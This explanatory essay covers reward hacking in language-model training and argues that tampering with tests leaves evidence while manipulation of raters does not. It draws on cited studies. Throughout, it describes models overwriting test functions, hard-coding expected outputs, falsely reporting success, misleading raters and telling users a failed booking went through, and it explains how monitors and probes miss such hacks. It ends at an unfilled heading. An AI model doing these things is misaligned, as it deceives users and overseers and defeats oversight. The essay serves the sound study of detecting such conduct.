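# Why training-time oversight catches tampering more easily than manipulation

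## Reward training and three ways to earn reward without doing the task

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then changes the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Developers of large language models use this method after a model has learned to predict text, to improve its conversation, mathematics, programming and use of software tools. The reward stands in for something developers want but cannot measure directly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, which stand in for working code. Reward hacking means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task.

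Developers look for reward hacking during training, and they can catch tampering more easily than manipulation. If a model alters a test file, anyone with the original can compare the two versions. Misleading a reviewer is harder to catch because the reviewer now believes something false.

### The training loop

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the exercise site LeetCode. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, with some randomness so that the answers differed, and a program ran all 256. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed every unit test (a short check that runs the code on one input and compares the result with the correct one). An update then adjusted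 the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. A full run had 400 steps.

The update depends on a quantity known as the advantage. For an answer with reward r, it is

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the 16 answers to the same problem and s is their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass. They earn 3.5 each and the other 12 earn 0.5, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 1.3. The passing answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failing ones about −0.6.

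On a problem the model cannot solve, all 16 answers earn 0.5, so every answer is exactly average and the update strengthens none of them. The formula does not account for how an answer earned its score, so if one answer reaches 3.5 by a trick, its advantage is about +3.9, more than twice that of an honest success in the previous case. It is also the only answer in the group that the update makes more likely.

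This arithmetic fits Wong and colleagues' results when they varied problem difficulty. When the tests had a loophole and nothing discouraged its use, every run on their standard, hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. They hypothesize that easier problems supply more correct answers for the reward to reinforce.

### Where the score comes from

The oldest arrangement for language models has a person read outputs and rate them. People are slow and training needs a great many scores, so developers usually collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the standard version, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in their survey, the reward model gives outputs a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), and the predicted probability that a person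 prefers a is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

A one-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Developers can also skip the human comparisons and prompt an existing language model to judge replies. In their second experiment, which used medical questions, Wong and colleagues had a larger model compare each reply with a physician's and return 1 or 0. In a blind check of 50 replies, human judgements matched the model's 96% of the time.

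The person, the reward model and the judge are all raters, whose judgements of an output become reward. A verifier is an automatic check whose result becomes reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how developers build verifiers for larger programming tasks. They take a public code repository, reset it to the state before a past bug fix, give the model the bug description, and run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Flattery cannot influence a verifier, but its record covers only what it checks. Wang and colleagues point out that a check of the final answer alone cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess.

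### One task the model cannot solve

One problem in the LeetCode experiment gives two sorted lists of numbers and asks for the median of all the numbers combined. The method's running time must grow only with the logarithm of the lists' total length. The problem statement includes two worked examples and a note that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the answer. In the examples, the lists [1, 3] and [2] have median 2, and the lists [1, 2] and [3, 4] have median 2.5. Suppose the model cannot find a correct method, and its reward may come from a reviewer, the tests, or both.

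The model can try to persuade the reviewer that wrong code is correct. It submits the code with a confident explanation, perhaps describing checks it never ran, and the reviewer approves. This is manipulation, which is reward hacking that works by changing what the rater believes, feels or notices. The tests are intact and the code is still wrong; only the reviewer's opinion has changed. The reviewer is poorly placed to notice the fault because they already believe the explanation. A colleague could find it by running the code on a few fresh lists. This is an example of an audit, a check of whether an accepted output is really correct that takes more effort than the original review. A wrong output that has got past the rater or verifier is called an accepted error.

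Tampering changes the tests, reward code, data or logs that produce or record the score. In the example from Wong and colleagues, who left this loophole open on purpose, the model's answer includes its own run_tests() function, which replaces the real one and approves anything. The reviewer's beliefs do not matter, because the machinery that produces the score has changed, and anyone who still has the original tests can run them and get a different result. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real one. Such a mismatch is an artifact, a trace of an action that can be inspected afterwards. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, lists other forms of tampering in software tasks, including weakened test conditions, altered expected outputs and tests marked to be skipped.

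The model can also leave the tests unchanged and special-case them, which means writing code that returns 2 for [1, 3] and [2], returns 2.5 for [1, 2] and [3, 4], and computes nothing. The code passes the known tests, but it contains a list of results instead of a method. Someone reading the code may notice the list, and testing one new pair of lists would expose it, but a verifier that runs only the known tests cannot detect it. Logs help only sometimes. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes agents that open the file of test cases and copy the expected outputs from agents that copy a worked example out of the task description. Only the agents that open the file leave a file access in the logs.

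A model can take more than one route in a single answer. For instance, it can special-case the tests and then tell the reviewer that the code is a general solution.

### Current models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven current models 20 small programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 episodes. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 103 of its 120 episodes without ever changing the tests.

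Across the five models, 27 of the 467 cheating episodes involved an edited test file. In the other 440, the model wrote its solution to pass the faulty test. An explicit ban on editing the tests probably made such edits rarer, but locking the test file would still have stopped few of these hacks. Ozer and Nti could count the other 440 because they had planted a test that no faithful solution passes. In 101 of the 467 episodes, two model judges agreed that the final report misrepresented the code as following the specification.

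It is unclear how much this reveals about the models' general conduct. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further episodes. Much of the cheating therefore came from how the models resolved an instruction with conflicting demands.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, encountered the problem in tests it had not designed to provoke cheating. It was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and above 270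 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered neither number a robust measurement.

Rates of reward hacking differ widely between models. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan recorded rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Where a monitor fits

A monitor is a separate check for reward hacking in a model's outputs, actions, reasoning or internal activity. During training, it runs after the answers are scored and before the model is updated. Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor. One was a language model that read each answer and rated how strongly it looked like a hack. The other was a probe, a small classifier that takes the internal activity of the model being trained as input.

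A developer can use the monitor only to flag behavior for people to review, leaving the rewards unchanged. METR commended OpenAI for extensively monitoring its internal deployments and for not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

With screening, the developer leaves flagged answers out of training. If the monitor flags the one answer in the group of 16 that reached 3.5 by a trick, the remaining 15 all have 0.5. The group then has no effect on what the model learns about scoring well, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the trick.

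A penalty keeps the flagged answer in but lowers its reward. Wong and colleagues usually subtracted 3.0, the reward for a correct solution, which would bring the trick from 3.5 down to 0.5, level with the honest failures. They also tried half that penalty, which would leave the trick at 2.0, still above every honest failure in its group. Doubling the penalty, which they tried too, would lower the trick to −2.5, and the update would push the model away from it. A trick that the monitor misses keeps its full 3.5 whatever the penalty.

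A monitor's detection rate is the share of real hacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags. On a benchmark of coding answers from before the monitored training began, Wong and colleagues' main monitoring model had a detection rate of 67.3% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 answers were hacks, the monitor would flag 673 hacks and miss 327. It would also flag 315 of the 9,000 honest answers, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers were hacks, as might happen early in training, it would catch about 67 of them and wrongly flag about 347 honest answers.

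Developers can adjust the threshold at which the monitor flags, but a setting that catches more hacks also flags more honest answers. At its strictest setting, the probe caught 13% of the coding hacks and flagged 0.8% of honest answers. At a middle setting, it caught 51% of the hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest answers. At the most sensitive setting, it caught 88% and flagged almost 40%.

### The claim to test

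Tampering tends to leave evidence outside the judge, while manipulation acts on the judge. If that is right, training-time oversight should catch tampering more often, provided somebody collects the evidence. Collecting it can be simple. For example, the benchmark *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) logs which files an agent opens and compares fingerprints of the evaluation code.

The benchmarks of Wong and colleagues allow a rough first comparison. In their medical experiment, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, which was meant to imitate a rater who likes agreement. The same monitoring model flagged 67% of the hacks in the coding task but 14% in the medical task, at nearly the same false positive rate. The gap is large and in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because medicine and programming differ in much besides the route to reward,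 and the monitor had no physician's answer to compare with the reply. Even in the coding task, a capable monitor missed a third of the hacks, although the replaced test function appeared in the text of every hacked answer and running the original tests identifies such a hack every time.

Tampering tends to be easier to catch than manipulation, but there are exceptions in both directions. A false statement that all tests pass is an attempt at manipulation, but anyone can refute it by running the tests. An edit to a test file is recorded in the repository, but the record doesn't include the reason for the edit, and programmers edit test files every day for good reasons.

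## Why a misled rater cannot report the manipulation

If the developer asked, the reviewer who believed the model's explanation of its wrong median code would say that the code was good and that the model had not misled them, because both answers depend on the same false belief.

### The argument

When reward comes from ratings, the rating is the only evidence of an output's quality that reaches the training process. Manipulation succeeds when the rater gives a bad output the rating they would have given a good one, so a successful manipulation leaves the same evidence of quality in the record as good work does.

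The outputs still differ, since one entry contains wrong code and the other correct code. But only someone who already knows which is correct can use that difference, and the rating was supposed to supply that knowledge.

The argument covers only successful manipulation. When an attempt fails, the reviewer notices, marks the answer down and perhaps complains. A developer who counts complaints therefore misses every attempt that worked. If reports fall from 5 to 2 per 1,000 answers, that could mean the model is trying less often or succeeding more often.

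The first premise is the weaker one, because developers often have some evidence besides the rating.

### The formal version

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the same problem for automatic verifiers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks supply the reward.) For a prompt x and a response y, R(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Correctness, c(x, y), is 1 if the response really accomplishes the task and 0 if it does not. They assume that

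c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) for every prompt and response,

which means that the verifier accepts every correct response. Its only mistakes are then accepted errors, where R = 1 and c = 0. Training changes neither function. It changes only how often the model produces each response.

Moya and colleagues give the monitor a detailed training record containing the prompts, the responses and the verifier's verdicts, along with the model's parameters, the probabilities it assigns to responses and the gradients that determine each update. The record contains no further information about correctness, so the monitor cannot rule out any assignment of correctness that satisfies c ≤ R.

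Proposition 4.1 is about detecting that accepted errors exist. The argument compares two training runs that start from the same model and use the same verifier and the same random choices. In one run every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are errors. At the first step, both runs draw the same prompt, the model writes the same response, and the verifier returns the same verdict, so the update is the same too. By induction, the two runs' records stay identical throughout training. If the random choices vary, the records have the same probability distribution. An alarm that goes off in 80% of runs with accepted errors must therefore also go off in 80% of runs without any.

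Suppose the developer learns from another source that some accepted responses are errors and wants to identify them. No monitor that uses only the record can guarantee better than chance accuracy on any accepted response, because by Proposition 4.2 there is a possible assignment under which the monitor mislabels that response with probability at least one half.

Proposition 4.3 also rules out a guarantee of making errors rarer without identifying each one. It considers controllers, which are rules that adjust the training updates using only the record. No controller can guarantee, under every possible assignment, that accepted errors become less likely while correct responses do not. Moya and colleagues apply this result to a common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from an earlier version of the model. The penalty limits how much the model changes, but it contains no information about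 whether the change is toward correct answers.

### Four accepted outputs

As a small example of how the proofs work, suppose a model can give five answers to a prompt and the verifier accepts the first four. The columns c₁ and c₂ show two possibilities for which answers are correct.

| Output | Probability | R | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
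| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second assignment, c₂ = R − c₁, swaps the correct outputs and the accepted errors. Under c₁, the model is correct with probability 0.5 and produces an accepted error with probability 0.3. Under c₂, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5.

Suppose a training step samples A, C, D and E. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantage formula gives each accepted output about +0.58 and E about −1.73. Neither c₁ nor c₂ enters the calculation, so the update and the record are the same under both.

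A monitor that labels C an error is right under c₁ and wrong under c₂. If a controller moves 0.1 of probability from C to A, accepted errors fall from 0.3 to 0.2 under c₁ and correct outputs rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Under c₂, the same change raises accepted errors from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts correct outputs from 0.3 to 0.2. The controller could reduce accepted errors under both assignments by moving probability from all four accepted outputs to E, but this would also reduce correct outputs.

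Four accepted outputs can be labeled correct or incorrect in 16 ways, only one of which contains no errors. All 16 produce the same record. An audit establishing that A is correct would eliminate eight of them, including c₂. Further verdicts from the same verifier would eliminate none, so Moya and colleagues use audits in their proposed correction to training.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a correct ending but a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model would have looked nearly perfect to anyone who saw only the reward. The researchers could tell it wasn't because they had the correct answer to every prompt.

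### Evidence outside the judge

The propositions rule out guarantees that hold under every assignment. As Moya and colleagues point out, they do not imply that every monitor fails on every task, because knowledge of the task can exclude some assignments. A language model that reads code, such as the monitor Wong and colleagues used, has such knowledge because it learned about programming elsewhere. The propositions follow almost directly from the assumption that training never observes c, and are useful mainly because they specify what a monitor has to get from another source.

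The proofs apply to a human rater only by analogy. They assume that the rater's approval, R, satisfies c ≤ R, meaning that good work is always approved. People sometimes reject good work, but this does not help the monitor, since allowing such mistakes only adds to the possible assignments. A more serious difference is that R is fixed in the proofs, whereas a person may approve an answer today and reject it tomorrow. Even with a human rater, though, training on approval alone cannot separate good answers from bad ones that the rater approves equally.

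Whether manipulation or tampering can be caught depends more on whether evidence exists outside the judge than on whether the judge is a person or a program. Code that special-cases the tests fools a verifier, while a false report that all tests pass fools a person only until somebody runs them. Tampering is also easy to catch only while someone has the original. If a model replaces the tests and the developer keeps only the resulting score, that score looks the same as one from an honest success.

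### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can reason sensibly and still reward the wrong thing if they cannot see part of the model's work. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics software on a user's computer and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

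Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0 to the rater, an openly reported failure −4, and a hidden failure −5. When the rater sees a log that shows no failure, they think there is a 20% chance that a failure was hidden and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the step. They therefore value the log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. The assistant earns more by hiding a failure (−1) than by reporting it (−4), even though the hidden failure is worse for the rater. Reporting would earn more only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

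Lang and colleagues write G for the true value of what happened and G_obs for the value the rater expects after seeing the visible part. The rater's overestimation error is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G),

which comes to −1 − (−5) = 4 for the hidden failure. The underestimation error, E⁻, is max(0, G − G_obs). They define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with a reference policy, where a policy is a way of choosing actions:

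- Deceptive inflation makes the average overestimation error larger and also makes the model look better to the rater.
- Overjustification makes the average underestimation error smaller but lowers the true value of the work.

A second example illustrates overjustification. An assistant installs a programming library, and by default the log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A suspicious rater takes the empty log as a sign that the assistant skipped the step, so the assistant learns to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Telling raters to be more suspicious may therefore lead the model to divert effort from doing the work to proving that it was done.

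Theorem 4.5 in the same paper assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best to the rater but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look it. In small simulations of the graphics example, the policy switched from hiding errors to open installation exactly where the theory predicted.

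A developer cannot always correct for the rater's blind spots by modelling what the rater believes. Theorem 5.2 shows that some differences in value may not affect the ratings, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. In the graphics example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. If a success without suppressed errors is worth 6 and a success with them is worth 4, the rater values the log at 5. If the values are 2 and 8, the rater also values it at 5. The ratings are identical, but training a model on the second pair of values would reward it for suppressing errors.

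This hidden remainder, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, disappears in some situations, including the library example. They tested the remedy, accounting for the rater's limited view, in four simulated settings where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. It succeeded in three, although they attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors.

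Lang and colleagues simplify by assuming that raters weigh every possible course of events by its probability, with some random error in their choices. They acknowledge that people do not do this, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also note that the problem would vanish for a rater who knew exactly how the model behaves and how the computer responds, since that rater could judge the model correctly without seeing the log or anything else.

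### Feedback tampering

The boundary between misleading a rater and changing the machinery that computes a score depends partly on what counts as part of the machinery. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, include the source of human feedback. They use "feedback tampering" for cases in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. They also mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, which they would count as tampering with the reward process. It is also manipulation, because it works by changing what the rater feels.

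The paper's main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that change the reward for rocks and for diamonds. An agent that simply maximises reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

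An agent that steps on one of the two squares changes a stored number, and a developer with a copy of the original can spot the change. If the agent instead walks around the user, it prevents a correction without changing anything, so to notice the problem, someone would have to know that the user meant to correct the reward.

One solution that Everitt and colleagues analyse is meant to supply the missing comparison. The agent estimates what reward the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy designed to influence the user as little as possible, and then pursues that reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this reward may be a good indication of what a "non-manipulated user" wants.

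A developer can store an original test file, but the opinion a rater would have held without the model's influence has to be estimated. The estimate is only as accurate as the agent's model of how people respond. Everitt and colleagues note that the method can require a lot of computation and that the agent may ignore a real correction if it predicts that the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Their results are theoretical and rest on assumptions that real systems may not satisfy, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

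### Later regret

One objection to the argument is that people often find out they were misled. A customer who trusts a recommendation and buys the wrong television will notice when it arrives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

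Users regretted the messages after sending them, but people usually rate a conversation at the time. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to flag those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Flagged conversations received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline, so immediate approval can be high even when an outside check finds cause for concern. This does not show that the assistant manipulated anyone. The classifier measured a risk of harm, users who leave ratings may be unusual, and some people may want to hand over decisions.

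In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed ratings on shopping assistants trained with simulated customers. When the customers rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, partly because the assistants claimed that products had features they lacked. When the customers instead learned the outcome of the purchase before rating, the value of purchases rose and the gap between satisfaction and value narrowed.

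The improvement came from information about the product, which the assistant's claims could not alter. Regret therefore supports the argument more than it refutes it, because the rater can report the manipulation once evidence from outside the conversation has corrected the false belief. Without such evidence, the rater may never feel regret. For example, someone who has accepted a flattering account of a family quarrel may not encounter anything that plainly contradicts it.

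### Disagreement and outside readers

Disagreement between raters can also reveal manipulation. If four reviewers reject an answer and a fifth approves it, the developer has reason to look again. This works when several people rate the same answer and the trick affects only some of them. The disagreement doesn't show which rater is wrong, since people also disagree about taste.

Ratings from ordinary users often fail the first condition, because each user rates only their own conversation. In simulations from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), models learned to behave harmfully toward the 2% of users who would reward harmful behavior and appropriately toward everyone else. The other 98% never saw the harmful conversations, so they could not disagree with the ratings. Williams and colleagues explain that paid raters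 are harder to target, because a model generally has no information about who will judge its answer and must rely on methods that work on average. But a method that works on most raters also leads them to agree with each other. In the graphics example, every rater who received the same incomplete log could make the same mistake.

The strongest objection is that some manipulation is obvious to anyone who is not its target. A stranger who reads a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user's drug habit can see the harm without the user's rating. Williams and colleagues found that separate language models could detect such overt behaviour but could miss subtler cases, such as an assistant that discouraged a customer from booking after its booking tool had failed. Removing flagged conversations from training helped in some settings but not others.

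Even when a misled rater cannot report manipulation, someone else may be able to detect it, which limits the argument. An outside reader supplies knowledge that the rating lacks, just as an audit of output A excludes half of the 16 assignments. How much this helps depends on what the reader knows. A second reviewer who reads the same confident explanation of the median code, and knows no more than the first, may approve the code too.

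## Experiments in which training rewarded misleading the rater

An experiment can measure how often people approve wrong work after reading a confident explanation, as long as the experimenter knows the right answers and the raters do not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such an experiment with paid raters. They describe it as the first systematic study of models that learn to mislead people without their developers intending it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

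### Raters with a few minutes per answer

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all.

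During training, the reward came from substitutes for the raters' verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

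Human raters then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The study used 250 questions from each dataset and paid raters more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model.

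| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong outputs were. Wen and colleagues call this figure the false positive rate, but it is unrelated to a monitor's false positive rate.

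With the task-specific reward model, raters rejected 59 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 35 after it. A developer who counted rejections would have thought the model was improving. The raters' overall error rate in that case was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Most raters contributed to the result, not just a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The raters also put in no less effort. In the reading task they used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

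The raters' comments partly show how training changed the model's wrong answers. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, or invented evidence that had little to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the rater wrote, whereas those from before training typically failed the first one.

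Wen and colleagues also trained models on real correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. The gap between approval and correctness therefore came mostly from what the reward measured rather than from reward training itself.

### Doubts about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenge the claim that this happened under ordinary training. They examined the published code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, so these models could judge whether an argument sounded good but could not check it. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of the passage. The researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it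 judged that 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained models picked the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A model in this position can't earn reward by being right, so it is less surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

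They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control experiment does not fully support this. They defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises. When they kept the newer model and the other changes but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the task, but does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy. Their definition is also narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is still earning reward without doing the task.

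Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters also lack time to check long texts. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentioned it. They do not dispute the general concern that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had already helped lead a study of that incentive with Williams. Chandna and colleagues found that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human ratings for either task.

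The critique therefore weakens the study as evidence of what normal training does, but it has less effect on the findings about raters. Whatever made the model persuasive, the raters had the passage in front of them, knew they would earn more for being right, and still accepted more wrong answers than before.

The time limit matters more for that finding. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes an average reader about 15 minutes, so nobody could have read it in three, and the raters accepted more than 40% of wrong answers even before the reward training. With an hour per question they would probably have caught more, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the raters' skill, so their results can't be used to estimate how many more. Hurried ratings are common, though. Wen and colleagues note that public comparison sites often collect them from anonymous users who spend about a minute.

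### A probe that did not carry over

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal activity would reveal what the raters missed. They started from a probe that had scored 99.3% AUROC on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 50%. On programs from the model that had learned to satisfy raters, the probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen's team replaced it with a small neural network and tried many settings.

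One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had two distinct ways of behaving, and its internal activity differed between them. A model that has learned to write plausible programs may do the same thing whether a program turns out right or wrong, leaving little for a probe to find. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their result covers one probing method on one small model, but it is a reason not to judge a monitor only by how well it catches planted deception.

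### Users who reward bad advice

The raters in that study judged output from a model they had not talked with. When a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, the rater is the person in the conversation, and the chatbot can adapt to them. Williams and colleagues studied this with simulated users because a trial on real people would have been expensive and, in some settings, unethical.

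They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four settings:

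- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling or drug use and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Users gave low ratings when they heard about errors, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- In advice conversations, users were wondering whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
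- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement, and the chatbot learned to agree with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in a second family of models, including one that was over three times as large.

The ratings failed for different reasons in the two settings. Anyone booking a flight would have been misled because nobody could see the tool's error, and showing users the error would have corrected their ratings. Users in the therapy setting approved even though they could see everything an outside reader could, so more information about the conversation would not have helped.

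Williams and colleagues used the therapy setting for the experiment in which the chatbot learned to target the exploitable 2% of users, because most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. Background notes described those users as gullible or dependent, but the chatbot also learned to tell users apart when the notes differed only in a favourite colour. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to judge from the conversation itself and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

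A spot check can easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users are exploitable, a developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from those users.

The simulation shows what training can do with ratings like these if people give them, but not how many real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of its conditions are artificial, because the booking tool always failed and harmful choices reliably led to good experiences.

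### What the filter let through

Williams and colleagues also tried using a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and veto the harmful ones. In the booking setting, the veto model could see the tool's error messages, and the researchers told it that users could not see them and that hiding an error from a user was deception.

The veto stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. A user who dropped the idea never heard about the error and had no reason to give a low rating. Williams and colleagues point out that users would probably have discovered the false claims eventually, while the steering seems harder to detect.

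A monitor with the tool's log can refute a chatbot's false claim that a flight is booked, but not a doubt it raises about the weather, which may even be good advice. To see the problem, a reader has to notice that the chatbot raised the doubt just after the tool failed and never mentioned the failure. The researchers knew that every booking had failed, so they could also measure this by counting how often the chatbot told the user.

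In the advice setting, as in the booking setting, the veto model missed much of the harmful behaviour, which stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations left after filtering were much less harmful than the chatbot's average, but the chatbot could still learn to behave badly from borderline cases that the veto model classified as harmless. A better detection rate would have helped less in these two settings.

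Williams and colleagues tried several versions of the filter. They gave the veto model a set of written principles, had it rate harm on a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them, which is closer to a penalty. No version was clearly best, and the benefits of the stricter scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

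After training in which 10% of therapy users were exploitable, the researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its motives before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it quite often showed a willingness to deceive them. These observations come from selected examples, and the researchers needed an extreme prompt to get any detailed reasoning.

### Standard tests and the GPT-4o update

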